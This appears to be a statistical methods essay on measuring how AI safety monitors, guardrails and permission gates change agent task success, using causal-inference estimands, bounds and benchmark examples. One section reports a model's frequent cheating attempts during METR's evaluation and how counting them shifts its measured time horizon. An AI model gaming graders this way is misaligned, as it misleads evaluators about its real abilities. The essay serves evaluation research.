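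When the guardrail blocks an action, the agent gets a short explanation and can propose up to two more actions from the same point. If the guardrail blocks all three, the run ends and counts as unsuccessful.

The agent completed 28 tasks (62.2%) safely both with and without the guardrail. With the guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), and 2 runs (4.4%) ended early after the retries. The number of safe completions stayed the same because the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one but halted one run that had succeeded without it. It also halted another unsafe run.

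Other estimands give different results for the same runs. Among finished runs, safe success rises from 28 of 45 to 28 of 43, or by 2.9 points. On the 43 tasks the agent finished both times, it rises from 27 to 28, a net gain of one task, or 2.3 points. Differences this small could easily be chance.

Halting an unsafe run also doesn't improve the guardrail's score under the composite rule, because an unsafe completion already counts as a failure. A safety team would probably consider that halt a benefit. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan are right to report unsafe completions separately, because a single success rate can reflect the useful work lost to a safety measure without reflecting the harm it prevents.

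### Asking what would have happened without the stop

An evaluator may want to know how the monitored runs would have gone if the monitor had not stopped any. ICH calls this a hypothetical strategy and says researchers must describe the imagined situation precisely. In its example, "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it.

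"If the monitor does not stop the run" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the monitor can send warnings but cannot stop runs. A company could deploy that version, so its effect is worth knowing. Suppose the 200 runs that only the monitor keeps from finishing would succeed 25% of the time with warnings alone, against 30% with no monitor. The monitored arm would then have 440 successes instead of 390, and the monitor would lower the success rate by 4 percentage points rather than 9.

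The same phrase could also mean that the agent never did anything that called for a stop. That would be a different agent, which nobody can deploy by changing the monitor. ICH is similarly doubtful about asking how patients would have fared if they had kept taking a drug that was making them ill, because being unable to tolerate the drug may itself be evidence against it. Hernán and colleagues go further and argue that researchers can't validly estimate the effects of treatment plans that could never happen.

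Hypothetical questions make more sense for events that will be rarer in deployment than in the test. If the test server crashes once a day and the production server almost never does, users care about the results without the crashes. The evaluator still has to explain why the two settings differ. This reasoning also doesn't apply to crashes that the monitor itself causes.

ICH's list also has a "while on treatment" strategy, which uses only what happened before the event.

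### Three time horizons for one model

The choice can matter far more than it does in the invented example. In June 2026 METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

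METR detected more cheating attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A cheating attempt doesn't remove the score, because the run still ends and the grading program still gives a result. It changes what the score means, since a pass no longer shows that the model can do the task. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
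|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the rule-breaking attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, is a composite strategy. It measures what the model achieves within the rules when breaking them forfeits the task. This may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes is a treatment policy strategy, which measures the model's ability to get a passing score by any means. This produces a time horizon longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure.

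Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated resembles comparing only finished runs. It would estimate the model's hypothetical performance without cheating, provided that those attempts would otherwise have gone like its honest runs on the same tasks. That is doubtful, because a model may cheat most when it can't find an honest solution.

Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to one half, so the tasks on which a strong model begins to fail are the most useful for estimating it. Without that data, the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

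METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI, and judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That seems reasonable. Averaging the three figures would have made little sense, since they measure different things.

METR tested one model and did not compare it with and without a safety measure. But suppose OpenAI trained the model not to cheat and changed none of its other abilities. If cheating counts as success, the measured horizon would drop sharply, and the model would seem to have lost much of its ability. The horizon would stay the same or rise if cheating counts as failure, because the model would now solve some of those tasks honestly. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore report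 either a large loss of ability or a gain.

### A monitor that only stops runs

ICH's principal stratum strategy restricts the question either to runs that would be stopped before scoring or to runs that would not. Restricting it to always-survivors, the runs that would be scored with or without the safety measure, gives the survivor average causal effect (SACE). The SACE shows whether the measure degrades the work that gets through.

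The SACE leaves out the effect of stopping runs. In the extreme case, a monitor sends no warnings, uses none of the agent's time and affects runs only by stopping them. A run that it leaves alone goes as it would have gone without the monitor, so Y(1) equals Y(0) for every always-survivor. The evaluator therefore knows before collecting any data that the SACE is zero.

Now suppose this monitor stops 700 of the 800 runs that would otherwise finish, including 440 of the 480 that would succeed. This leaves 40 successes in every 1,000 monitored runs. Counting early endings as failures gives a loss of 44 points, from 48% to 4%. Comparing finished runs gives a loss of 20 points, because 40 of the 100 runs that still finish succeed, against 60% without the monitor. The SACE is still correctly zero, because those 100 runs would also have produced 40 successes without the monitor. But a report that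 the monitor "has no effect on performance" would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to use it.

A stricter monitor can have a better SACE than a milder one. In the original example, suppose the monitor's warnings do no harm to 400 of the 600 always-survivors, which succeed 75% of the time in both arms. The success rate of the other 200 falls from 60% to 45%, which accounts for the whole loss of 30 successes. A stricter monitor stops those 200 runs as well. Its always-survivors are the 400 unharmed runs, so its SACE is zero, compared with minus 5 points for the milder monitor. But only 300 of every 1,000 runs succeed under the stricter monitor, and the loss over all runs doubles from 9 points to 18.

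The two SACEs are averages over different runs, so an evaluator can't use them to rank the monitors. For each comparison, the evaluator should at least report the size of the SACE's group, as ICH recommends for principal strata. "Minus 5 points among 60% of runs" is much harder to misread than "minus 5 points". The evaluator should also report the effect on the share of runs that finish, which falls by 20 points in the example. ICH likewise says that when a drug saves lives, the average measurement in survivors can't be the only outcome of interest.

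### The dispute over the SACE

Statisticians disagree about whether the SACE is worth estimating. Much of the argument goes back to *Principal Stratification*, in which Pearl (2011) examined the basis of the method and invited others to clarify its value. In one reply, *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, Joffe (2011) concluded that the usual estimand for outcomes cut off by death is "by itself of little practical value" for estimating the effects of interventions.

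In *Imagine a Can Opener*, Dawid and Didelez (2012) argue that statisticians assume the problem away when they sort patients into groups that nobody can observe. A doctor choosing a treatment doesn't know which patients would survive whichever treatment they received, so an effect among those patients doesn't tell the doctor whom to treat.

Dawid and Didelez's deeper objection is that the strata may not exist. A patient belongs to a stratum only if there is a fact about what would happen to that patient under each treatment. They accept that there is such a fact only when features that someone could in principle measure beforehand fully determine the response. A perfectly rational person with known preferences might meet that condition, but real people often react differently from how they said they would. If their reactions are partly random, it makes no sense to ask which stratum they are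 in.

This objection applies to AI agents too, since the same agent can finish a task on one attempt and run out of time on the next. Suppose an agent finishes a task half the time in each arm. If the same attempts would finish in both arms, half of all attempts are always-survivors. If every attempt that would finish in one arm would fail to finish in the other, none are. Data from separate runs in each arm can't distinguish these cases.

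Unlike a doctor, an evaluator who controls the software can sometimes fix much of the randomness in a run by setting the starting value of the agent's random number generator. The run then includes a particular sequence of random draws, so there may be a fact about how it would end in each arm. This is harder to arrange when a provider runs the model on its own servers.

Hernán and colleagues raise the practical objection again, calling the effects in a principal stratum "of no direct relevance for decision makers" who want to implement a treatment. They prefer populations defined by features that researchers can observe when treatment begins. For a monitor, that would mean reporting the effect separately for easy and hard tasks, with early endings counted as failures. A company could use the result to monitor only some kinds of task.

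They also point out that estimating a principal stratum effect generally takes strong assumptions that researchers can't verify even with a perfectly executed trial. The method's users largely agree. Lipkovich, Ratitch and colleagues (2021), in *Using principal stratification in analysis of clinical trials*, warn that every method for ordinary two-arm trials relies on such assumptions, so researchers should test how much their results depend on them.

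Defenders reply that some questions are about such a group. Mealli and Mattei (2012), in *A Refreshing Account of Principal Stratification*, consider the framework useful when researchers define an effect by something that happens between treatment and outcome.

A panel at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* discussed whether an HIV vaccine lowered the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without it. Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who those people are, either in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that he and his colleagues had made a principal stratum effect the primary estimand of a landmark trial. They had thought the vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, so it made sense to ask whether it helped people who became infected anyway.

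Lu and Ding, in *The roles of estimands and assumptions in causal inference*, argue that critics confuse the choice of an effect with the choice of assumptions. Their example is the effect among patients who would keep to their treatment in either arm. In their view, the scientific question should determine the effect, and knowledge of how the data arose should determine the assumptions. If the assumptions are too weak to give a single number, researchers can report a range of possible effects. If the assumptions are strong, researchers can show how the estimate changes when they fail. Lu and Ding concede that the usual assumptions are strong and untestable, but think researchers should improve the methods rather than abandon the estimand.

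The dispute remains open. In *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, call the strategy "conceptually controversial" and do not take a side.

Lu and Ding answer the complaint about assumptions well, but the critics are right about usefulness. Even an exact SACE wouldn't be enough for a company to decide whether to switch the monitor on. That decision affects every run, including those the monitor would stop, so the company needs the loss of 9 points and some measure of the harm prevented. If the company could monitor some runs and not others, it would need effects for groups it can recognise in advance, and it can't recognise always-survivors in advance.

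The SACE is more useful to the engineers who maintain the monitor. If it is minus 5, warnings account for 30 of the 90 lost successes and stops for the other 60, so changing the stopping threshold could recover more successes than rewriting the warnings. If the SACE were minus 15, the warnings would account for all 90. The engineers can use this information without knowing which runs are always-survivors.

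They may be able to learn the same thing more directly by testing a version of the monitor that only sends warnings. That experiment compares whole arms and doesn't require principal strata. The SACE is most useful when they can't run that experiment, for instance because another company supplies the monitor as a fixed product. Hernán and colleagues mention another alternative, the separable direct effect, which covers only the ways a treatment affects the outcome without affecting the competing event.

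### Matching the estimand to the decision

An evaluation can report several estimands, as long as the evaluator names the main one in advance. The success rate among finished monitored runs is also useful as a description. A customer who receives only finished software may reasonably want to know that 65% of it passes the tests, whatever the reason for that rate.

| Decision or question | What to estimate | Result in the invented example |
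|---|---|---|
| What does deploying the monitor cost in useful work? | Success over all runs, with early endings counted as failures | −9 points (39% against 48%) |
| Does the monitor degrade the work that gets through? | SACE, with the share of always-survivors | −5 points among 60% of runs |
| Should the monitor lose its power to stop runs? | Hypothetical effect of a monitor that only sends warnings | −4 points, if the 200 runs would succeed 25% of the time |
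| How many more tasks will need a restart or a person to take over? | Effect on finishing over all runs | 20 more per 100 runs |
| Should a gate include human reviewers who can correct commands? | Final score whether or not a reviewer helped | no reviewers in the example |
| How often does finished work from the monitored agent pass? | Success rate among finished runs in arm 1, as a description | 65% |
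| Does the monitor prevent enough harm to justify its cost? | Effect on harmful actions over all runs, alongside the cost in useful work | harm not measured |

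## Bounding the effect when runs are lost

When some scores are missing, an evaluator can still work out how much they could change the effect. If every score is 0 or 1, the evaluator can try both values for each missing score and see how far the effect moves. The lowest and highest effects compatible with the data are called bounds.

Suppose for now that all 2,000 runs in the invented example finished, but the grading program lost the scores of 200 unmonitored runs and 400 monitored runs. These scores are missing rather than undefined, and the evaluator wants the average effect over all runs.

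The monitor's effect is lowest if all 400 ungraded monitored runs failed and all 200 ungraded runs without it succeeded. The monitored arm then has 390 successes out of 1,000 and the other arm has 680, so the effect is minus 29 percentage points. The effect is highest if all 400 ungraded monitored runs succeeded and the other 200 failed, which gives 790 successes against 480, or plus 31 points. The true effect could be anywhere between these bounds.

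If each arm has N runs, with s known successes and u unknown outcomes, the bounds are

lowest effect = (s₁ − s₀ − u₀) / N

highest effect = (s₁ + u₁ − s₀) / N

where the subscript gives the arm. The evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about why the scores are missing. The drawback is that the bounds widen quickly. Their width is the share of scores missing in one arm plus the share missing in the other, which is 60 points here, and losing just 10% in each arm would make them 20 points wide. The method also needs a lowest and a highest possible score, so it can't handle an outcome with no upper limit.

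### Permission gates in a simulated bank

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) used these bounds to compare ways of controlling an AI agent that serves the customers of a simulated bank. In arm A, the agent's actions only had to pass structural checks, such as whether their arguments were valid. Arms B and C kept those checks and added a permission gate, which judged each action that would change the bank's records. The gate in B used the same language model that ran the agent, while the gate in C used a separate service that picks from a fixed list of verdicts. If a gate withheld an action, the agent could make two more proposals, and a third denial ended the run.

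The agent attempted each of 90 tasks three times per arm. In a smaller set of runs, it attempted 60 of those tasks once per arm and had to search the bank's documents with BM25, a keyword search method, instead of being given the relevant ones. Some runs in both sets had no usable result.

| Documents | Arm | Runs | Successes | Known outcomes | Unknown outcomes | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
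| Supplied | A: structural checks | 270 | 121 | 260 | 10 | 44.8% to 48.5% |
| Supplied | B: language model gate | 270 | 81 | 263 | 7 | 30.0% to 32.6% |
| Supplied | C: fixed-choice gate | 270 | 70 | 263 | 7 | 25.9% to 28.5% |
| BM25 search | A: structural checks | 60 | 15 | 47 | 13 | 25.0% to 46.7% |
| BM25 search | B: language model gate | 60 | 8 | 57 | 3 | 13.3% to 18.3% |
| BM25 search | C: fixed-choice gate | 60 | 9 | 55 | 5 | 15.0% to 23.3% |

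With the documents supplied, C would have 77 successes even if all seven of its unknown runs had succeeded, and B has 81 known successes. The effect of using C instead of B is therefore between minus 6.67 and minus 1.48 points. B would also have fewer successes than A even if all of B's unknown runs had succeeded, so the order of the three arms is the same whatever the unknown outcomes were.

Khatchadourian had planned a significance test that required every outcome in B and C to be known, but 14 were unknown, so he could not run it. He instead describes the 77 tasks on which all three attempts had known outcomes in both arms. On those tasks, C's success rate was 3.03 percentage points lower than B's, and the 95% interval for the difference (C minus B) was minus 7.79 to plus 1.73.

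This interval includes zero and the bounds don't, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Khatchadourian computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the 77 complete tasks, so it shows how much the average might have changed with a different draw of tasks. The bounds cover all 270 runs in each arm, across all 90 tasks, and vary only the 14 unknown outcomes. C certainly completed fewer of these runs than B, but that could be partly due to which tasks were in the test.

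With BM25 search, either B or C could be the better of the two, since C could be anywhere from 3.33 points worse than B to 10 points better. A stays ahead of both even in the least favourable case, where it has 15 successes to C's 14. Of the 21 unknown outcomes, 18 came from runs that hit a limit on how much text the system would send to the agent's model. If that limit will also exist in deployment, an evaluator could reasonably count those runs as failures, which would leave three outcomes unknown.

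The bounds also don't show why the gates reduced completion. In the main set, 71 of B's runs ended on a third denial. In 67 of these, the material was too long, so the system automatically withheld the action without calling the gate's model. A gate that accepted longer inputs might have done much better.

Unknown outcomes were much less of a problem in *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), which tested whether a coding agent does better when it plans before it starts work. Two models attempted each of 40 tasks three times in each of three ways of working, which made 720 runs. Of these, 719 had an outcome. The other had none because the agent asked for a tool it wasn't allowed to use while planning, and retries didn't solve the problem.

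Letting the planner read the problem description raised the success rate by 16.25 points if the lost run counts as a failure and by 16.67 if it counts as a success. This 0.42-point difference is small compared with the width of the 95% intervals, which are 7.1 to 25.4 points in the first case and 7.9 to 25.8 in the second. Comparing this kind of planning with no planning gives a difference of minus 10.00 or minus 9.58 points. The upper end of that interval moves from 0.0 to plus 0.4, so a reader who checks only whether the interval extends past zero would treat two nearly identical results differently. I would count the lost run as a failure because the agent itself caused it to end, but the choice barely changes the estimates here.

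### Trimming to bound the SACE

In the original example, the unscored runs actually ended early. Their scores are undefined, so the evaluator can't fill in a worst or best value. The evaluator can still bound the SACE, because every always-survivor has a score in its assigned arm.

Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, derived bounds for this problem. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a version called Lee bounds, which economists use widely. Lee bounds assume monotonicity, which in the example means that no run finishes only because of the monitor.

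The 600 runs that finish with the monitor are then all always-survivors, and 65% of them succeed. Because runs were assigned at random, the other arm should also contain about 600 always-survivors, mixed with 200 runs that the monitor would have stopped.

Of these 800 finished runs, 480 succeeded and 320 failed. If the 200 runs that the monitor would have stopped were all failures, removing them leaves 480 successes among the 600 always-survivors, or 80%. If they were all successes, 280 successes remain among the 600, or 46.7%. The SACE is therefore between 65 − 80 = −15 points and 65 − 46.7 = +18.3 points. This range includes both the true value in the example, −5 points, and the misleading +5 points from comparing finished runs.

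There is a compact formula for any score that is 0 or 1. Let s be the share of all runs in an arm that finish and succeed, f the share that finish and fail, and p₁ the share that finish with the measure. Then

lowest SACE = (s₁ − min(s₀, p₁)) / p₁

highest SACE = (min(f₀, p₁) − f₁) / p₁

In the example, the bounds are (0.39 − 0.48) / 0.6 = −0.15 and (0.32 − 0.21) / 0.6 = +0.183. The "min" matters only when the arm without the measure has more successes, or more failures, than there are always-survivors. The lower bound is the loss of 9 points over all runs, divided by the 60% of runs that are always-survivors. This would be the effect if every run that the monitor stopped would have failed anyway.

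For scores on a scale, the evaluator sorts the finished runs in the unmonitored arm by score. Removing the lowest quarter gives one bound, and removing the highest quarter instead gives the other. If the measure only helped runs to finish, the evaluator would trim the monitored arm instead.

Imai (2008), in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, proved that Zhang and Rubin's bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds are valid without further assumptions. Under the same assumptions, no other calculation from the same table of counts can narrow the range of minus 15 to plus 18.3.

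Trimming made the bounds much narrower in Lee's own application, a study of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. He wanted to measure the programme's effect on wages, which he could observe only for people with jobs. Almost four years after random assignment, about 61% of the people offered the programme had a job, against 57% of the control group. Lee therefore trimmed 6.8% of the employed people in the programme group. This gave bounds of −0.019 and +0.093 for the effect on the logarithm of wages, or roughly a 2% fall to a 10% rise. By comparison, filling in the lowest and highest plausible wages for everyone without a job gave bounds of −0.75 and +0.80, a range that includes both halving and doubling wages.

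Trimmed bounds can be narrow even when many outcomes don't exist. At week 90, about 54% of people had no wage, yet Lee's bounds on the effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. Almost equal shares of the two groups had jobs, so he had almost nothing to trim. The width of trimmed bounds depends mainly on the difference between the two groups' finishing rates, whereas the width of worst-case bounds depends on the total number of lost outcomes.

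An evaluator can narrow the range further by assuming that always-survivors do at least as well, on average, as the other finished runs in the same arm. In the example, always-survivors would then succeed at least 60% of the time without the monitor, so the SACE would be at most plus 5, the same value as the naive comparison of finished runs. The assumption is reasonable if the monitor mostly stops struggling agents, but wrong if it stops agents that cut corners and pass the tests.

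### How much depends on monotonicity

Suppose the evaluator allows for the possibility that the monitor helps some runs finish. Without the monitor 80% of runs finish, and with it 60% do. The always-survivors, which would finish either way, must be at least 40% of all runs, because the two percentages add up to 140%, which is 40 points over 100%. They can be at most 60%, because only 60% of runs finish with the monitor.

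The bounds are widest at 40%. In the arm without the monitor, 400 of the 800 finished runs are then always-survivors, and between 80 (20%) and 400 (100%) of those could be successes. In the monitored arm, 400 of the 600 finished runs are always-survivors, and between 190 (47.5%) and 390 (97.5%) of those could be successes. The SACE could therefore be as low as 47.5 − 100 = −52.5 points or as high as 97.5 − 20 = +77.5 points.

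Evaluators don't have to choose between full monotonicity and no assumption at all. They can set a limit on the share of runs that finish only with the measure and see how the bounds change:

| Largest share of runs that finish only with the monitor | Smallest share of always-survivors | Bounds on the SACE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (monotonicity) | 60% | −15 to +18.3 |
| 5% | 55% | −25.5 to +29.1 |
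| 10% | 50% | −38 to +42 |
| 20% (no assumption) | 40% | −52.5 to +77.5 |

Even if only one run in 20 finishes because of the monitor, the bounds grow from 33 points wide to almost 55. An evaluator who relies on monotonicity should therefore believe that it holds without exception. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an artificial example in which the treatment has no effect on people who would always be in the sample, and monotonicity doesn't hold exactly. Lee's method produces bounds of 0.02 to 1.46, which exclude the true effect of zero. The paper proposes a weaker, probabilistic version of monotonicity.

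Freiman and Small (2014), in *Large Sample Bounds on the Survivor Average Causal Effect*, found the same dependence in data on 722 men from another US job training experiment. With monotonicity, the effect on the logarithm of income was between −0.15 and +0.26. Without it, the bounds were −1.16 and +1.15, so the programme might have cut a typical man's income by about two thirds or about tripled it.

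If the two finishing rates add up to 100% or less, there might be no always-survivors, and the data give no useful bounds without monotonicity. This is true of the previous section's extreme monitor, because 80% of runs finished without it and only 10% finished with it. Even under monotonicity, the SACE in that evaluation could be anywhere from minus 60 to plus 40 percentage points, because the 100 always-survivors could all be successes or all be failures in the arm without the monitor.

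### When a safety measure helps runs to finish

A monitor that can only stop runs satisfies monotonicity almost by design, provided that it doesn't slow the agent down or affect other runs.

Most safety measures can also save runs that would otherwise have been lost. A permission gate may block a command that would have crashed the run. A warning may break a loop in which the agent repeats a failing command until its context is full. Warnings also change the text that the agent sees, and therefore everything it writes afterwards, so some runs will finish by luck when they would otherwise have timed out. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) stresses that monotonicity requires every subject to respond in the same direction, so an average tendency to stop runs isn't enough.

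Khatchadourian's BM25 runs probably include a failure of this kind. If the gates never made a run scorable, arms B and C could have a larger share of known outcomes than arm A only by chance. But 95% of B's runs and 92% of C's had a known outcome, compared with 78% of A's. With 60 runs per arm, the gap between A and B is almost three standard errors. A likely reason is that the gates ended some runs on a third denial, which counted as a failure, before those runs reached the size limit that would have left their outcomes unknown. An evaluator who assumed that gates "only remove runs" would wrongly trim arm A.

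The main check on monotonicity is a comparison of finishing rates, which Imai derives directly from the assumption. This comparison is worth making within each group of tasks as well as overall. If the monitor lowers the finishing rate on most tasks but raises it on database tasks by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false. The evaluator could still trim a different arm in each group if the monitor plausibly affects finishing in the same direction for every run within a group.

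When the finishing rates are equal, Lee suggests comparing the two arms' finished runs on their features from before assignment. Under monotonicity, equal rates mean every finished run is an always-survivor, so the finished runs in both arms should have the same mix of tasks. If those in one arm have many more long tasks, the measure must be stopping some runs and rescuing others. The gate's log can also provide evidence of rescues, since a run that finished after the gate blocked a destructive command probably needed the gate to finish.

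None of these checks can establish monotonicity. Lee calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable" when researchers know only each subject's assignment, outcome and whether the outcome exists. In Rubin's case of four equal groups, Lee's method would trim nobody and put both bounds at zero, even though the drug helps always-survivors. Evaluators should therefore report the wider bounds that don't assume monotonicity alongside the narrower ones, unless the measure can only stop runs.

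### Narrowing the bounds with task length

An evaluator can often narrow the bounds without another assumption by using what is known about each task before the run starts. Suppose half the tasks in the invented example are short and half are long, where length is a separate label from the difficulty label used earlier. On short tasks, 80% of runs are always-survivors and the monitor alone stops 10%. On long tasks, the shares are 40% and 30%. Without the monitor, always-survivors succeed on 80% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and the runs that the monitor would stop succeed on 60% and 20%. The monitor lowers the success rate of always-survivors by 5 percentage points on both kinds of task.

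These numbers add up to the same totals as before. The evaluator now sees them separately:

| Tasks | Arm | Runs | Finished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Without the monitor | 500 | 450 | 350 |
| Short | With the monitor | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Long | Without the monitor | 500 | 350 | 130 |
| Long | With the monitor | 500 | 200 | 90 |

On short tasks, the evaluator has to remove 50 of the 450 finished runs without the monitor. The success rate among the remaining 400 is 87.5% if all 50 were failures and 75% if all 50 were successes. The monitored rate is 75%, so the SACE on short tasks is between −12.5 and 0 percentage points.

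On long tasks, the evaluator has to remove 150 of 350 finished runs. Removing only failures leaves 130 successes among 200 runs, or 65%. Removing as many successes as possible takes out all 130 successes and 20 failures, so the rate falls to zero. Subtracting each rate from the monitored rate of 45% gives a SACE between minus 20 and plus 45 percentage points.

Two thirds of the always-survivors are on short tasks, so the overall bounds are ⅔ × (−12.5) + ⅓ × (−20) = −15 and ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 45 = +15. Without the length label, the upper bound was 18.3, because the evaluator had to allow for the possibility that all 200 runs stopped by the monitor would have succeeded. The separate counts rule this out, because 150 of those runs were on long tasks and only 130 long runs succeeded. The lower bound is unchanged because both groups have enough failures to remove.

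The overall gain is modest, but the result for short tasks is useful. If monotonicity holds, the monitor doesn't improve always-survivors' work on short tasks, and an evaluator couldn't have learned that from the pooled counts. The label also strengthens the assumption that always-survivors do at least as well as other finished runs. If that assumption holds within each group, the overall SACE is between minus 15 and plus 0.8, which nearly rules out an improvement.

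How much a label helps depends on how well it predicts the score. Lee illustrates this with a label that perfectly separates high earners from low earners. Everyone within each group earns the same, so trimming doesn't change the group's average, and the upper and lower bounds can meet. In the job training data, Freiman and Small found that knowing who had a high school diploma changed the bounds only slightly, from −0.15 and +0.26 to −0.16 and +0.24. A simulated dataset with a highly predictive label gave far narrower bounds. For an AI evaluation, a task's success rate in earlier runs may be a better label than its length.

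The evaluator should choose the labels before seeing the results, and shouldn't use so many that the groups become small. In a group of 20 runs, the two arms' finishing rates can easily come out in the wrong order by chance, and the evaluator would then trim the wrong arm.

### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far treat the observed counts as exact. Another 2,000 runs of the same experiment would produce slightly different counts and therefore different bounds, so each bound needs its own standard error. The trimmed bounds have more sources of error than an ordinary average, because the finishing rates that determine how many runs to remove vary by chance, as do the success rates. In Lee's Job Corps analysis, uncertainty about how much to trim was the largest source of error in the programme group's upper trimmed average.

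If the runs in the example are independent, the standard error is about 3.9 points for the lower bound of minus 15 and 3.4 points for the upper bound of plus 18.3. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of minus 22.6 to plus 25.0, which covers the whole range between the true bounds with at least 95% probability. Evaluators usually care only about covering the true effect, and for that Lee recommends a narrower interval from Imbens and Manski. When the bounds are far apart, the true effect can't be close to both of them, so extending each end by about 1.64 standard errors is enough, which gives minus 21.4 to plus 24.0.

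More runs would shrink only the extensions. With 100,000 runs in each arm, the interval would be minus 15.6 to plus 18.9, barely wider than the bounds. To narrow the bounds, the evaluator needs better labels, stronger assumptions or a different experiment.

Runs usually aren't independent, because evaluators run the agent on the same task several times and attempts at the same task tend to end alike. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks therefore provide less information about how the agent does on other tasks than single attempts at 1,000 tasks. Khatchadourian deals with this by resampling whole tasks, as do Zhang and colleagues. For trimmed bounds, the evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and takes all the runs on each drawn task from both arms. They then recompute the finishing rates, the number of runs to trim and both bounds. They repeat this a few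 thousand times and use the standard deviation of each bound across the repetitions as its standard error. If the evaluator used a length label, they should draw the short and long tasks separately.

These standard errors become unreliable when the two finishing rates are nearly equal, because chance may decide which arm the evaluator trims. Lee advises reporting the untrimmed comparison as well. A cautious evaluator can use the range that covers both intervals.

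Worst-case bounds for missing scores also need to be widened for sampling error if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other tasks. The interval for Khatchadourian's 77 complete tasks implies a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. Widening his bounds on C minus B accordingly gives about minus 10.7 to plus 2.5, so C might do as well as B on a new set of banking tasks. A's lead over B is more secure, since it was at least 12.2 points on the scheduled runs and is still about 6 points after a similar adjustment.

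## Estimating one number and testing its assumptions

With bounds of minus 15 to plus 18.3 percentage points, the monitor could either help or harm the work that gets through. An evaluator who wants a single estimate of the SACE has to add an assumption they can't fully check against the data.

One line of algebra shows what is missing. Let a be the success rate of always-survivors without the monitor, and let b be the success rate, also without the monitor, of the runs that the monitor would stop. Under monotonicity, always-survivors are three quarters of the finished runs in arm 0, so

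0.75a + 0.25b = 0.60

The SACE is 0.65 − a, but we can't calculate it because we have only one equation for the two unknowns, a and b. (In the invented example, a is 0.70 and b is 0.30.) *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) describes an earlier problem, which is that random assignment shows how many patients survive in each arm, but not how many would survive in both. Assuming monotonicity gives that share, but a and b are still unknown.

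Each method below uses a second piece of information. Most of the medical papers assume that treatment can only help people survive, so the treatment and control arms are swapped in these descriptions to suit a monitor that only stops runs.

### Weighting runs by their principal scores

Principal ignorability is the assumption that a and b are equal among runs with the same recorded features. It lets the evaluator use the principal score, the probability that a run with given features belongs to a given stratum. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (Ding and Lu, 2016) shows how to turn these scores into weights.

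For the short and long tasks from the last section, the evaluator first uses the finishing rates to calculate weights. On short tasks, 450 runs finish without the monitor and 400 finish with it, so about 400 of the 450 are always-survivors, and each of the 450 gets a weight of 400/450, or 0.889. On long tasks, the weight is 200/350, or 0.571. The evaluator then calculates the weighted success rate in arm 0.

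| Tasks | Finished without the monitor | Always-survivors among them | Weight per run | Successes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 450 | 400 | 0.889 | 350 (77.8%) | 311.1 |
| Long | 350 | 200 | 0.571 | 130 (37.1%) | 74.3 |
| All | 800 | 600 | | 480 (60.0%) | 385.4 |

The weighted rate is 385.4/600, or 64.2%. The monitored rate is 65%, so the estimated SACE is plus 0.8 points.

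The true effect is minus 5 points. Weighting corrects for the monitor stopping more runs on long tasks, which removes 4.2 of the 10 points of bias. The other 5.8 points remain because, even on tasks of the same length, the runs that the monitor would stop are worse than always-survivors.

An evaluator who records many features of each run can't make a table for every combination. Zhou and colleagues explain that the evaluator can instead fit an ordinary model in each arm to predict whether a run finishes, then calculate the principal scores from the two sets of predictions. Neither model uses the run's outcome score. Ding and Lu recommend settling the weights before looking at any outcomes, so that an analyst can't try different weights until the result looks good.

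The evaluator can also check the weights by testing whether, after weighting, the finished runs in arm 0 have the same mix of features as those in arm 1. For example, easy tasks make up 57.5% of finished runs without the monitor and 70% with it. If weighting by length left the share without the monitor well below 70%, the evaluator should add difficulty to the weighting model. A good match on recorded features does not show that unrecorded features match.

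Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, argue that versions of principal ignorability are "quite strong in practice". They also find that weighting generally works better than dividing people into subgroups by their principal scores.

The assumption looks especially strong for AI agents. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about half the variation in a coding agent's scores came from repetition alone, so two attempts at the same task can go very differently. An attempt that makes a mistake in its third command may be more likely to fail and more likely to be stopped by the monitor, and nothing recorded before the run could have predicted that mistake.

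Better statistical models still need principal ignorability and monotonicity, and *Doubly robust estimation and sensitivity analysis with outcomes truncated by death* (Tong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers can't verify either from the data alone. The paper's method combines a model of survival with a model that predicts the outcome from the recorded features. If both assumptions hold and there is enough data, the estimate is right when either model is right. The method also handles several ordered arms, such as no monitor, a mild one and a strict one, provided that each stricter setting stops every run that a milder one would.

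### Matching runs on the same task

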